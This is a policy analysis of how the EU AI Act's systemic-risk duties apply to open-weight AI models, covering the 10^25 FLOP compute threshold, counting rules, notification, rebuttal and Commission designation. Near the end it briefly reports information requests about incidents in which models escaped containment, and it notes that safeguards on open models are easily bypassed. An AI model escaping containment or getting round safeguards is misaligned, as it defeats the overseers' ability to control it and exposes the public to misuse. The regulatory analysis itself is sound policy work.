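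Other measurements can help check these figures. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI covered January 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks and private ones, which developers cannot practise on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of cyber capabilities in July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

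| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General (ECI) | 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
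| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The newest figure, from 16 October 2026, concerns cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The newest general figure is from May. It is slightly higher than the 2025 figure, but this is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the new figure lies well inside the earlier confidence interval and the method changed. In cyber, AISI's comparison suggests that the gap has narrowed, since its earlier internal tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months.

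These results partly support the objection. A closed model has usually had similar abilities for several months before an open one matches it, so an open release rarely introduces an entirely new capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

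Still, an attacker may not be able to use everything a closed model can do, because the company running it can refuse requests, monitor accounts and block users. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open models because no one controls access. It also reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. On this view, the lag of four to seven months gives defenders a head start, and the outcome depends on how well they use it.

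The disagreement is therefore largely about which models to compare an open release with. A typical release adds little capability beyond the best closed models, but each new leading open model adds something to what people can already download and modify. The comparison with downloadable models is more relevant for misuse that a closed provider would detect and stop, while the comparison with closed models is fairer when they already permit the misuse.

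Although open models trail closed ones on average, Epoch AI also found that the gap sometimes closed completely. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. In such a period, nobody can learn in advance what the open model can do by studying a stronger closed one. An exemption for all open models would cover such releases.

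I think the main weakness of the marginal-risk objection is that someone has to evaluate a model to find out how much risk it adds. Low marginal risk can be a good reason to conclude that a model needs few further safeguards, but it's a poor reason not to examine the model. Article 55 leaves room for lighter safeguards. The European Commission expects risk measures to be "proportionate to the systemic risks", so a provider whose tests show that its model adds little risk should have less to mitigate.

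The objection can also be raised under the definition of high-impact capabilities. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, a provider whose model is well behind them can argue that the model does not belong in the upper tier. The provider of a closed model that has fallen behind can make the same argument, and openness does not strengthen it.

### Competition

The last objection is that open developers may be less able to afford the duties. Much of the cost of testing and documenting a model does not depend on how much the model earns. A company that sells access can recover this cost from its customers, but one that gives its weights away may have no comparable income. Strict duties could then push capable developers towards closed deployment and leave the most advanced models to a few large firms. This would also harm smaller businesses, which can adapt an open model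 for a fraction of what it cost to train.

An exemption for openness would be a clumsy remedy, because many developers of open-weight models are not small. Epoch AI's dataset includes open-weight releases from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba. Such companies would benefit as much as a start-up would, and could avoid evaluating a model by publishing its weights. Lawmakers addressed a similar advantage in recital 106, under which all providers have to follow EU copyright rules so that none gains an edge in the EU market by applying lower standards.

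Relief based on size would address the concern more directly, and the Act already provides some to both open and closed providers. Recital 109 in the text from the Council of the EU calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises to comply, which "should not represent an excessive cost".

Businesses that adapt an open model seldom take on the provider's duties themselves. The European Commission treats them as new providers only if they change the model significantly, which as a rule of thumb means using more than a third of the original training compute. It expects few modifications to reach that level at present. These businesses may even benefit when a model loses the exemption, because the original provider must then give them information about the model and keep that information up to date.

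The objection is still strongest for a company between these groups that trains models near the frontier, publishes them, and earns little from them, but is too large to count as a small or medium-sized enterprise. It gets no relief for its size or its openness. How much this discourages it from publishing depends on how the cost of compliance compares with the cost of training the model, and on whether closed deployment would earn enough to justify keeping the weights private.

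## When training compute puts an open model over the line

Whether an open-weight developer takes on the systemic-risk duties usually depends on how much compute went into training its model. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The count covers every stage of training. The threshold is the same for open and closed models, though some of the counting rules affect open-weight developers differently.

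### Why compute stands in for capability

The upper tier is meant for models with certain capabilities, but capability is hard to use as a legal threshold. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and scores depend on which tests people choose and how hard the developer prepared for them. Compute is easier to use. Developers reserve their chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will need. The European Commission also points out that compute combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in a single number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission gives this reason for its lower rule of thumb of 10^23 FLOP, but it applies equally well here. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

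Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, and the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy". A large training run on poor data can produce a weak model, while better methods can get more out of a small run. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that weaken the link further: more efficient training, distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. The count also covers only the compute used to build and improve a model, not the compute it uses to answer users, although many models solve harder problems when they can work on them for longer.

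The law presumes that a model over the threshold has high-impact capabilities until its provider shows otherwise, even though nobody has yet tested it or concluded that it is dangerous. A model below the threshold may also have these capabilities. Article 51(1)(a) covers any model that has them, "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

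The Commission is supposed to specify the technical tools through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that amend or supplement details of the Act. It had not done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so training compute, through the presumption, was the only measurement that required a model's original developer to notify the Commission.

### What goes into the count

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples of what does and does not count.

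| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
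| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has produced for training. A developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10. Before the guidelines came out, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that developers cannot isolate the compute behind the synthetic portions of a dataset. Counting the discarded samples removes part of this difficulty, since a developer does not have to trace which samples reached the final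 training set. It still needs records of how much it generated and with which model.

The treatment of distillation leaves a larger gap. A distilled model's compute total includes the compute its parent model uses to produce private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent, even if the same company trained it. Producing an answer takes far less compute than training the model that produces it, so a small open model can gain much of a large model's ability and still have a low total.

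Publicly accessible synthetic data is the only item in the table where openness can lower the total. The Commission excludes this data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason fits data a developer finds online better than data it generated itself and could easily measure. But the wording covers both, so a developer that publishes its own synthetic dataset could apparently leave out the compute it used to generate it. Publishing the model's weights does not lower the total.

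If a company builds on somebody else's open weights, the compute used to train the original model counts toward the total. For example, if the original took 6×10^24 FLOP and the company trains it with another 5×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25. The company may have trouble finding out the original model's figure, because the open-source exemption does not require developers to publish their training compute.

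Later development counts as part of the same model only if the provider does it or someone does it on the provider's behalf. Thousands of outsiders can therefore fine-tune an open model without moving its provider closer to the compute threshold. The provider's own updates count even after release. A developer could publish a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP under the open-source exemption, then lose the exemption by training an improved version that takes the total over the threshold.

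### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers can choose any method of estimation. The European Commission describes two. The first works from the design of the model:

**C ≈ 6·P·D**

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

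D counts a token each time the model trains on it, so in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens has a D of about 10 trillion. In another example, a model has 3.8 billion parameters and is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a long text, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models.

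The Commission offers this formula only for some "dense" models, meaning those that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides their parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The guidelines do not mention this design, but they contain a more general rule that covers it. That rule multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. Idle experts perform no operations, so P should be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, rather than the total.

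A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, needs about one twenty-fifth of the training compute that its total size would suggest. People who judge an open release by its total size can easily misjudge whether it crosses the line.

The second method works from the hardware:

**C = N·L·H·U**

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed in operations per second and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they reach. In one example, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

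Utilisation is often the hardest of these to estimate, and any error in it changes the compute estimate by the same proportion. If a run assumed to have 50% utilisation actually had 40%, it used a fifth less compute than estimated. Developers often train with less precise numbers because chips process them faster, but the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision.

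### A model just over the line

Suppose a developer pre-trains an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The developer then uses 2.4×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning and 0.6×10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data. A model of the same active size could generate about 7.5 trillion tokens with 0.6×10^24 FLOP, because generating a token requires only the prediction step, which takes two operations per active parameter.

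| Stage | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: 6 × 40×10^9 × 30×10^12 | 7.2×10^24 | 7.2×10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4×10^24 | 9.6×10^24 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.6×10^24 | 1.02×10^25 |

The hardware formula can serve as a check on the first row. With the Commission's figures for the H100, 4,000 chips running for 42 days would perform about 7.2×10^24 operations.

Pre-training alone leaves the model well under the line, but the later stages take it 2% over. If the developer published the synthetic data, and the Commission read its exclusion for such data literally, the total would drop back to 9.6×10^24 FLOP. As with any numerical threshold, a developer could also stay under by training slightly less, probably with no noticeable loss of capability.

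The European Commission asks for a compute estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The invented model's true total could therefore be anywhere from 7.1×10^24 to 1.33×10^25 FLOP, on either side of the line. The pre-training figure alone would have stayed below the line, since even 30% more would be only 9.4×10^24 FLOP.

In general, given the margin of error, an estimate establishes which side of the threshold a model is on only if it is below about 7.7×10^24 or above about 1.43×10^25. Between those values, two developers with identical models could in good faith report numbers on opposite sides.

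The guidelines allow a 30% margin for honest error, but nothing in them suggests that a provider may subtract it before comparing its estimate with the threshold. If its best estimate is 1.02×10^25, it has to notify. It also has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, which makes a conveniently low estimate risky.

### Notifying the Commission

The two-week deadline in Article 52 can expire before training starts. Providers allocate computing resources before a large pre-training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the model's total compute before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If not, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout development.

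When the developer of the hypothetical model must notify depends on what it planned. If it intended all three stages from the start, it would expect to use 1.02×10^25 FLOP and would have to notify at the outset. If it planned only the pre-training and decided on the other stages after seeing the results, it would have two weeks from when it could foresee crossing the threshold. Early notice matters more when a developer intends to publish the weights, because fewer options remain after release.

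The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The hypothetical developer would report 1.0×10^25 FLOP, which appears to be exactly at the threshold, so it would have to show in its explanation of the method that the unrounded estimate was higher.

A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to notify the Commission if the original has high-impact capabilities and the modification is large enough. This matters particularly for open-weight models because anyone with enough chips can train them further.

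If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission classifies it later.

### Contesting the presumption

When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue under Article 52(2) that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission will ask whether it has presented well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so raising some doubt about the model's abilities will not be enough.

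The most promising argument is that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. Because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, a provider that shows their absence has also shown that there is no systemic risk. The main evidence is benchmark results. A provider that notifies before training has no results yet, so it can submit forecasts instead, for example by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability:

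- the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the amount of training data;
- how the developer selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model;
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will be able to use, and the length of text it can handle.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, and how well that amount of compute still indicates whether a model is among the most advanced. The invented model, at 2% over the threshold, starts with a stronger case than one at five times the threshold. The presumption should also become easier to rebut over time, because 10^25 FLOP becomes weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced as leading developers train with more compute.

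A provider could also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The Commission rules out the most obvious form of this argument by refusing to accept safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control, and someone has to keep assessing those risks. This makes practical sense, because if safeguards could take a model out of the upper tier, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to check that they worked. It is hard to see what argument remains, and the guidelines give no example of one that would succeed.

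The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first sends a draft decision, and the provider has a right to see the file and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. Even then, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much stronger, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

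### Whether openness could be a ground

Neither Article 52(2) nor the European Commission's guidelines mention openness as a reason for lifting the classification, but nothing expressly rules it out. A provider might argue that openness is such a reason in one of two ways, and neither looks strong.

The provider could argue that openness is one of the model's "specific characteristics". But it would have to show why openness means the model poses no systemic risk, and a model has the same capabilities under any licence. The Act also defines general-purpose models regardless of how they reach the market, which suggests that the release method is not a characteristic of the model.

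The provider could also argue that openness reduces the risk, because outside researchers will find flaws and defenders can use the model. But this is an argument about mitigation, which the Commission does not accept as grounds for rebutting the classification. A closed provider cannot escape the classification even with safeguards it runs itself, and the open provider would be relying on future work by people it does not control. Allowing the argument would come close to restoring, through the rebuttal procedure, the exemption that Articles 53 and 54 withdraw.

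Openness can still help with evidence. Independent researchers will probably have tested any earlier models a developer has published, and their results make its forecasts for the next one more credible. Outsiders usually can't test the new model in time, because they need its weights and the notification may come before training.

A developer can also argue that open models usually lag behind the best closed ones. The Commission would have to consider this argument because it concerns capability. Whether it succeeds depends on how close a model must be to the leaders to count as one of "the most advanced models", and the Commission has not set a distance in months or benchmark points. Most open models near the compute threshold could rebut the presumption if the Commission counts only models that match the single best one, but a lag of four months may not be enough if it means a broader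 leading group.

### The dispute over 10^25

Lawmakers expected the threshold to change. According to recital 111, it "should be adjusted over time" to reflect developments such as better algorithms and hardware, and capability benchmarks should supplement it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to act, but considerable freedom to decide when action is necessary.

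By spring 2025, the Commission had acknowledged that the threshold was out of step with the market. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave two reasons in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Many models had probably crossed the threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. If too many ordinary models are over the threshold, the Commission should raise it, but that would make it easier for very capable models to stay under it. Regnier also mentioned benchmarks and designation, which avoid this conflict because they do not depend on compute.

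France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Mistral AI was an obvious French candidate for this relief, since its Large 2 model was already over the existing threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, as LexisNexis notes.

Germany's government later proposed changing the test as well as the compute threshold. It submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, according to a working paper of the Council of the EU. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, which appears to describe the same proposals, reports that the government wanted the criteria for high-impact capabilities to include more than computing power. In November the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticised thresholds based on a single quantity as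 a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical approach over another.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising the 10^25 FLOP threshold. He was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and their reason had little to do with helping European companies. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs explained that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They thought the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but might soon cover too many. If dozens of companies had to follow the chapter, its rules would be too heavy for many of them, and pressure to weaken the rules for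 everyone would probably grow.

Bertuzzi reported that Bengio and other experts also wanted a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already contains one, but only for exceptional cases. That would be a poor fit if most models above the compute threshold no longer warranted the systemic-risk classification. A broader mechanism would let the Commission remove the classification from those models without changing the threshold each time.

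In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that the training compute threshold captured all the frontier models of the time. This is compatible with the complaints from Paris and Berlin, which were about the other models it captured.

The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update at a meeting on 18 September, and it preferred a delegated act to tying the matter to the wider simplification of EU digital law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised". If the Commission keeps to that order, it will revise the threshold before it has worked out the capability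 measures that could compensate for the threshold's faults.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute threshold in April 2026, and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July, did not change Article 51, and the original threshold was still in place when enforcement began in August.

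Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament research note updated on 21 October 2026, describes the changes made that year and lists the coming milestones without mentioning a new threshold. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, would be well placed to advise on one, since the European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's fields of expertise. But the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, gives the panel's work areas as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The panel can still propose other topics. Even a prompt decision would not take effect immediately, because Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three.

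### What a higher line would do for open models

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP would no longer fall under the presumption. Unless the model belonged in the systemic-risk tier for another reason, the benefit to its provider would depend on how it had released the model.

| Release of the model | Duties with the line at 10^25 | Duties with the line at 10^26 |
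|---|---|---|
| Open, and meets the conditions of the exemption | All duties in both tiers | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Open weights under a restrictive licence | All duties in both tiers | Lower tier only, including technical documentation |
| Closed | All duties in both tiers | Lower tier only, including technical documentation |

Providers of qualifying open models would gain the most from a higher threshold. Like all providers with models between the old threshold and the new one, they would no longer have the systemic-risk duties, but they would also regain the open-source exemption. Developers in that range would therefore have a reason to choose a permissive licence, which the present threshold does not give them. The change would also help mid-sized developers that publish strong models and earn little from them, without requiring lawmakers to write an exception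 for openness.

With a higher threshold, the AI Office would hear about fewer models in advance. A model below the threshold with high-impact capabilities would still belong in the upper tier under Article 51(1)(a), but its provider would no longer have a compute figure to show when to notify the Office. The Office would have to identify the model itself, possibly only after the weights were public. More efficient training makes this more likely, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Raising the threshold would therefore be safest if the Commission also introduced capability benchmarks, so that a strong model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP could still trigger a notification.

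Lowering the compute threshold in response to DeepSeek would give the AI Office earlier notice of efficient models, but many more open developers would lose the exemption and have to prove that their models were far from the frontier.

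## How the Commission can designate an open model below the line

The Commission can move a model into the upper tier however little compute went into training it. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

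### Two kinds of designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* page uses "designate" for two different decisions, one about a model's capabilities or impact and one about providers that should have notified the Commission but did not.

| | Equivalent capabilities or impact | Failure to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | Articles 51(1)(a) and 52(1) |
| Typical model | Below 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
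| Systemic-risk duties begin | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision | When the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities |
| Fine for not notifying | No | Possible |
| Right to request reassessment | Yes, after six months | Not under Article 52(5) |

A developer that stayed below the line therefore does not face backdated duties if the Commission designates its model under Article 52(4). But the change is abrupt for a developer that had the open-source exemption. Its duties expand from a copyright policy and a training-data summary to the full set, and the Commission mentions no grace period. A provider outside the EU also cannot meet one of those duties on time, because it must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market, and the model is already there.

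A model below the line that matches the most advanced models is a harder case, because it already belongs in the upper tier without a Commission decision. Read literally, Article 52(1) also requires its provider to notify the Commission. But the Commission's guidelines tie notification to compute, so a provider that relied on them would have little reason to expect a fine for not notifying. The Commission could give the provider legal certainty by designating the model under Article 52(4), in which case the duties start with the decision.

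A provider whose model is designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission has to consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

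The best new reason for lifting a designation will often be that other developers have moved ahead. High-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, so a model that was nearly as capable as those in January may be well behind by September. If the Commission lifted the designation, an open model that still met the licence and publication conditions should regain the exemption.

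### The seven criteria

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact. The left column below follows the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

| Criterion | Evidence for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Anyone can count them |
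| (b) Quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens | Mostly what the developer discloses |
| (c) Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of other variables such as the estimated cost, time or energy consumption of training | Outside estimates, unless the developer publishes a figure |
| (d) Types of input and output (such as text to text, text to image, or several types at once), the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each, and specific types such as biological sequences | Visible in the release, though others can add more |
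| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its adaptability to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to | Anyone can test the model, but its tools depend on who runs it |
| (f) Whether it has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to 10,000 or more registered business users in the EU | No complete record of who uses downloaded copies |
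| (g) Number of registered end users | No complete record |

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the annex does not weight the criteria. The Commission can therefore designate a model that scores low on some of them.

Openness makes criterion (e) easier to apply, because the AI Office can download the model and test it without the developer's help. But it can make criteria (b) and (c) harder to apply, because a provider with the open-source exemption has no duty to keep technical documentation, and the Office may have to ask for information that nobody has compiled.

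Criterion (d) allows the Commission to compare models within a speciality. A general-purpose model that also works with protein or DNA sequences might deserve designation even if its general test scores are unremarkable. A model that handles only such sequences is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, in which case Chapter V does not cover it.

### Who counts the users of downloaded copies

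No one can fully count an open model's users. A company that sells access to a closed model has customer accounts, but someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't have to register with anyone. The developer may know how many people use its own website or app, and a cloud company that hosts the model knows its own customers, but neither has records of private copies.

The annex does not specify with whom users must be registered or who must have made the model available to them. If only the developer's own customers count, a very widely used open model could have no registered users. If every customer of any company offering the model counts, a cloud company with more than 10,000 business customers in the EU would trigger the presumption just by adding the model to its catalogue, even if few of them ever tried it. Neither reading is a good measure of actual reach, and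 the Commission's guidelines on designation do not resolve the ambiguity.

Download figures are an imprecise measure of how many businesses use a model. One company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, while a single download may serve thousands of employees. The figures also cover the whole world unless the repository reports EU downloads separately. A million downloads therefore can't prove that a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could still cite download figures as evidence of reach under the first half of criterion (f), together with the number of products and modified versions that others have built on the model.

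It is less clear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Recital 111, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, treats a significant impact on the market "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, and recitals can't override the articles. A provider could therefore challenge the designation of a popular but mediocre model. Evidence of reach should carry more weight when the Commission has to decide whether a model near the frontier is close enough to it.

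The Commission can amend Annex XIII by delegated act to specify and update its criteria, so it could set out how to count downloads and hosted copies. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks can also reflect how a developer will place a model on the market and how many users the model may affect.

### Tools and training that others add

Downloaded weights can't search the web or run code until somebody connects them to software that can. A narrow reading of "the tools it has access to" would cover only what the developer supplies, so many open models would appear to have none.

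A broader reading better fits the criterion's purpose. When a provider contests its classification, the European Commission advises it to describe the model's "expected tool use", which suggests that foreseeable tools matter. If the developer trained the model to operate a web browser, or common software lets users connect one in minutes, the AI Office has good reason to test the model with a browser. A system that one specialist firm spent a year building is weaker evidence about the model itself.

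The Commission can also consider how easily outsiders can teach the model new skills through further training, because criterion (e) includes a model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The AI Office could test this by fine-tuning a copy. But if a modification needs a great deal of compute and expertise, the Office should perhaps attribute the resulting abilities mainly to the modifier.

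### How an alert works

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, so its wording does not cover an alert that a model is as capable as the leading models. This matters little because the Commission can also designate the model on its own initiative.

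The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. They can ask for hearings to gather evidence.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel with the facts, its reasons and a contact point for the provider.
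4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to take measures, such as requesting information or evaluating the model, or to close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.
5. If it decides to act, it informs the member states' representatives on the AI Board before it begins.

An alert does not classify the model, and the AI Office can close the alert without further action. The panel may find an open model easier to investigate than a closed one, since its members can examine the weights. To obtain a developer's internal records, the panel has to ask the Commission to request them, and at least a third of the panel's members must support doing so. The panel could have difficulty finding a contact point if the developer is a loose group outside the EU, because under the open-source exemption the group does not have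 to appoint a representative.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to compensate for its limited powers in the first year, until its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for ten of those twelve months.

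### A strong model trained cheaply

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7×10^24 FLOP. Some of the training data comes from another company's much larger closed model, and generating it takes another 0.3×10^24 FLOP. The compute used to train the larger model does not count, so the total is 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the line. Independent tests then show that the new model performs about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier.

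Annex XIII lets the Commission designate this model, but several of its criteria have the same weakness as the compute threshold. The model looks ordinary by parameter count, dataset size and training cost. The Commission would need to rely on its benchmark results and the quality of its data, perhaps with evidence of wide use, and explain why these outweigh the small amount of compute. It has a good answer, because distillation and more efficient training make compute a poor guide here.

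The Commission would be wise to use private tests as well as public benchmarks. Distillation can teach a small model to imitate a large one on familiar questions without giving it the same ability on new ones. If the small model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, its provider would have a strong argument against designation.

The model's four-month lag behind the leaders is the harder problem because, as when a provider contests the compute presumption, the outcome depends on how close to the leaders a model must be. If the Commission accepts only a very small gap, the model would not qualify on capability, and the Commission would have to designate it based on impact, where the evidence for downloaded models is weakest. If the Commission compares the model with a broader leading group, it could designate the model without settling how to count users.

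If a company distils its own closed frontier model into a small open one, the small model might share its parent's classification without designation. Everything the company develops from one large pre-training run counts as a single model, and the European Commission names distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. However, excluding the parent's training compute from the small model's count makes little sense unless the two are separate models. The better reading is probably that a small model is new if it had its own large pre-training run, but not if the company made it by compressing the parent's weights.

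### The record up to December 2026

The Commission's main announcements about enforcement in 2026 report no designation or qualified alert. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) describes the AI Office's new powers and the panel's first meeting but names no designated model. The panel's page, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

The fullest account of the panel's work is from 25 November. The European Commission says that after a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. The account also mentions the Office's "first enforcement actions" but doesn't describe any of them as a designation.

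This silence is stronger evidence about designations than about alerts. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The panel's transparency rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations but do not expressly mention alerts, so the panel could have sent one without the public knowing. The list might not show which models the Commission designated, because it must also include those that entered the upper tier through their capabilities.

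### Designation after release

The Commission will usually designate an open model below the line only after its weights are public. The model's compute is too low to require early notice to the Commission, and recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. Outsiders then need time to test it, the panel needs time to vote, and the AI Office may want to run its own evaluation. The provider should also have a chance to respond before the Commission decides. Apart from the two weeks for handling an alert, these steps have no fixed deadline.

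By the time the Commission designates an open model, thousands of people may have copies. Designation imposes duties on the provider but does not by itself require anyone to delete or update a downloaded model. The provider can release a safer version, stop distributing the old one and warn companies that use it, but it can't make them switch.

The duties can still produce useful information. Hospitals or software companies may learn from evaluations which attacks to prepare for, and incident reports can show how people misuse the model. Companies building on the model gain a right to documentation that they lacked under the exemption.

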